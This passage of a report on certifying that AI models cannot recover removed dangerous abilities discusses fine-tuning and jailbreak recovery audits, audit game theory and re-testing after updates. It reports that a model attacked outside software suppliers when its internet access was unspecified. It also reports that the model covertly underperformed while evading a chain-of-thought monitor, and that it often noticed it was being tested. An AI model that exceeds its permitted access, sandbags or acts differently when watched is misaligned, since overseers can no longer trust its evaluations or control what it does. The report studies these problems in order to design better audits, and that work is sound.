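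Above all, the bound covers only requests like those tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rate measured under one set of instructions would be a misleading estimate of the rate under the other.

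Random tests give no bound on the failure rate for requests that an adversary chooses. A model might fail on one phrase in a trillion, which random tests would almost never find, but someone who knew the phrase could succeed every time. One of OpenAI's tests partly addresses this by letting automated attackers adjust their approach after each answer. When the attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures resistance to those attackers, and a more skilled one could still do better.

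### A specification for a recovery audit

A claim about whether a capability can be recovered means little without a definition of the attack. The table sketches one for the exploit-code order. The numbers are illustrative, although several come from the attacks described earlier.

| Item | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Every public app and programming interface, with filters on, and any fine-tuning service | All the weights, with no filters |
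| Data | Public security documents for use in prompts, and harmless training texts if customers can fine-tune | Harmless texts, part of the forget set, and exploit tutorials the provider has not seen |
| Compute | As much as a customer can buy in a month | Fine-tuning on anything from ten texts to 300 million text fragments |
| Attempts | 400 calls per task for each of ten attackers | 20 runs per dataset, with different methods, learning rates and shuffles |
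| Comparison | A model never trained on exploit material, under the same attacks | The same |
| Pass mark | No attacker completes more than 1% of practical exploit tasks | In the worst run, the model scores at most 5 points above the comparison model and completes no more than 5% of practical tasks |

The tasks should include writing working exploits for deliberately flawed programs on isolated machines, and the worst result should decide the outcome.

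A comparison model that was never trained on the removed material helps to distinguish recovery from new learning. Suppose fine-tuning raises the restricted model's score on security questions from 28% to 48%, and the comparison model's from 27% to 45%. Most of the restricted model's gain is probably new learning. If it had reached 60%, the extra 15 points would suggest that its weights still held much of the missing knowledge. The specification also needs an absolute limit on the score after fine-tuning, because a skill is equally dangerous whether the model recovers it or learns it again.

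Detecting a small difference between two models' scores takes many questions. With 500 questions and scores near 50%, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of about six points between two equally good models. Measuring the gap to within three points would take about 2,100 questions per model, or fewer if the auditor gives both models the same questions and compares their results on each one.

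The model never trained on exploit material is the most expensive item, because it requires full retraining. A provider could instead train pairs of smaller models, one with exploit material and one without, and apply its unlearning method to the exploit-trained model in each pair. The provider would then have to state in the certificate that it assumes results on small models carry over to the large one.

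Auditors should also test their attack on a version of the model that has the ability but has learned to refuse, which they could request from the provider. If the attack doesn't restore the ability in that version, its failure on the restricted model is no evidence that the ability was removed.

Even a well-tested attack gives only a lower bound on what someone could recover:

highest score among attacks tried ≤ highest score among all possible attacks.

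More attempts can raise the left-hand side but never lower it. On Łucki and colleagues' RMU model, for example, one attack gave a recovered share of 17% and another gave 100%. A certificate should therefore list the attacks that failed rather than claim that recovery is impossible. OpenAI likewise describes its capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because more prompting, fine-tuning or different software around the model could reveal more capability.

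Refusals can lower the measured score further. On 60 questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, it scored 90.0%. The experts' consensus score was 80%, so whether Astra scored above or below it depended on how OpenAI counted those responses. An auditor assessing whether a capability can be recovered should use the higher score, or remove the model's refusals and test again.

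### Models that recognise tests

Tests of a model's outputs are informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. A model might behave more safely when its input looks like a test, or it might underperform and so appear to lack an ability it still has.

To measure how well it could detect deliberate underperformance, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on 400 questions from WMDP. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitoring model then checked Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the answers that had changed from right to wrong, compared with nearly all of those from the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none from either model. OpenAI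 concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result does not show that it hides abilities without being told to. Its score also stayed far above the 25% expected from guessing. But a dishonest provider could add a similar instruction during an audit. OpenAI withheld the instruction from its monitors to make the test realistic, but a real auditor should insist on seeing everything the model receives, including the system prompt.

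Astra's chain of thought also often included remarks that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo therefore thinks the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere. Astra may have recognised tests more often than these figures show, because a model can act on signs of a test without mentioning them.

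The sampling bound is weaker if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and it recognises half of the 300 tests. Only the other 150 are informative, so the upper bound rises from 1% to about 2%. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound.

More realistic tests should help. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce the next turn, with simulated responses from the software tools. Another model, asked to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated ones, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models.

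Fine-tuning attacks are probably less vulnerable to this problem. The auditor can train the model on correct answers to some questions, which rewards it for using what it knows, and then test it on other questions, as Deeb and Roger did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says its findings show the need for auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### The audit as a game

A provider that expects weak inspections may decide that full compliance is not worth the cost. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this decision as a game between a provider and an auditor, using requests to delete personal data as the example.

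The provider chooses how thoroughly to unlearn. Its choice is the ε from the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning, and a larger ε means less thorough unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model less useful. If η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G is a constant for the model, its usefulness is

u(ε) = −Gη²/ε.

The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, each of which costs c. The provider has to pass all of them. In the simplified version of the model, the chance of detecting a violation is

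D = 1 − e^(−mε).

If the provider fails, it pays a fine p and has to unlearn again to a minimum standard ε₀. The two sides try to maximise

provider: u(ε) − D × [p + u(ε) − u(ε₀)]

auditor: γ₁(pD − cm) − γ₂ε,

where γ₁ is the weight the auditor gives to fines minus inspection costs, and γ₂ is the weight it gives to thorough deletion.

When inspections are unannounced, neither side sees the other's choice in advance. The auditor's best number of inspections is then (1/ε) ln(pε/c), or zero if the fines would not cover the cost. The table applies this formula to a fine of 20 and a cost of 1, values from Lin and colleagues' simulations. Fractional numbers of inspections are averages.

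| Provider's ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

As unlearning becomes less thorough, the auditor at first inspects more, but then inspects less because serious violations are easy to find. When people ask for more data to be deleted, full compliance costs the provider more, so it unlearns less thoroughly. Lin and colleagues' main result, which they call the audit paradox, is that the auditor does best by inspecting less if fines and deletion requests are both high enough.

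They also find that the auditor always gets a higher payoff by announcing the number of inspections in advance. But this does not necessarily protect the public better, because fines count toward the auditor's payoff. An auditor that cares mostly about revenue would announce fewer inspections, and the provider would then unlearn less.

The analysis assumes that inspections are independent, that the auditor has the most powerful test mathematically possible, and that both sides know how much unlearning costs. Inspections of the same model will often miss the same things, so repeating them should help less than the formula predicts. Lin and colleagues set the model constant G using a digit classifier with only 7,850 parameters. They also compare their predictions with auditing trends in China and the EU, but China and the EU differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the predictions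 well.

Another weakness of the detection formula is that it makes no allowance for a provider that meets the minimum standard. In the simulations that standard is ε = 0.1, and a provider exactly at that level would fail a set of seven inspections about half the time. A real auditor would need a test that separates acceptable from unacceptable unlearning.

The numbers do not apply to an order about exploit code, because nobody can measure ε for a whole field of ability. The analysis of incentives is still useful. A regulator could announce how often it will inspect, so that providers know the risk, and keep the test questions secret, so that providers cannot prepare.

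### Re-testing after updates and fine-tuning

A certificate applies to the version that the auditor tested. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than those it first released, so a model's name may not identify the version tested. A certificate should include a cryptographic hash of the weights (a short code that changes if any weight changes) and the versions of the filters and system prompt.

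The type of update determines which tests the auditor has to repeat. If the provider changes a filter on a hosted model, the auditor has to test outputs again and run new attacks through the service, but the results of earlier attacks on the unfiltered weights are still valid. New weights require both tests through the service and attacks on the weights. So does a compressed copy, because rounding the weights could undo unlearning. For small updates, the provider could first rerun every attack that worked before, as OpenAI does with known jailbreaks. An auditor should also repeat the recovery tests when researchers publish a stronger attack, even if the model has not changed.

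When customers fine-tune a hosted model, the provider runs the training and serves the result, so it should be responsible for the restriction. It can test each customised model automatically before release, and the auditor can check a sample. If a service hosts 10,000 customised models and 300 chosen at random all pass, up to about 100 of the others may still fail. Repeating the unlearning after the customer's training may help, but Yu and colleagues found that local methods usually worked most slowly on the material a model had learned last.

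The original developer of an open-weight model cannot test every altered copy. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning on ten texts takes far less, so a company that undid a restriction that way might not take on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

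Dividing responsibility according to the budget in the recovery claim would be fairer. Suppose a developer certified that its model would withstand fine-tuning on 300 million fragments. If a customer then accidentally restored exploit writing by fine-tuning the model on a few company emails, the developer should be responsible for the false claim. A customer who trained the model on a billion fragments of exploit tutorials should be responsible for the result.
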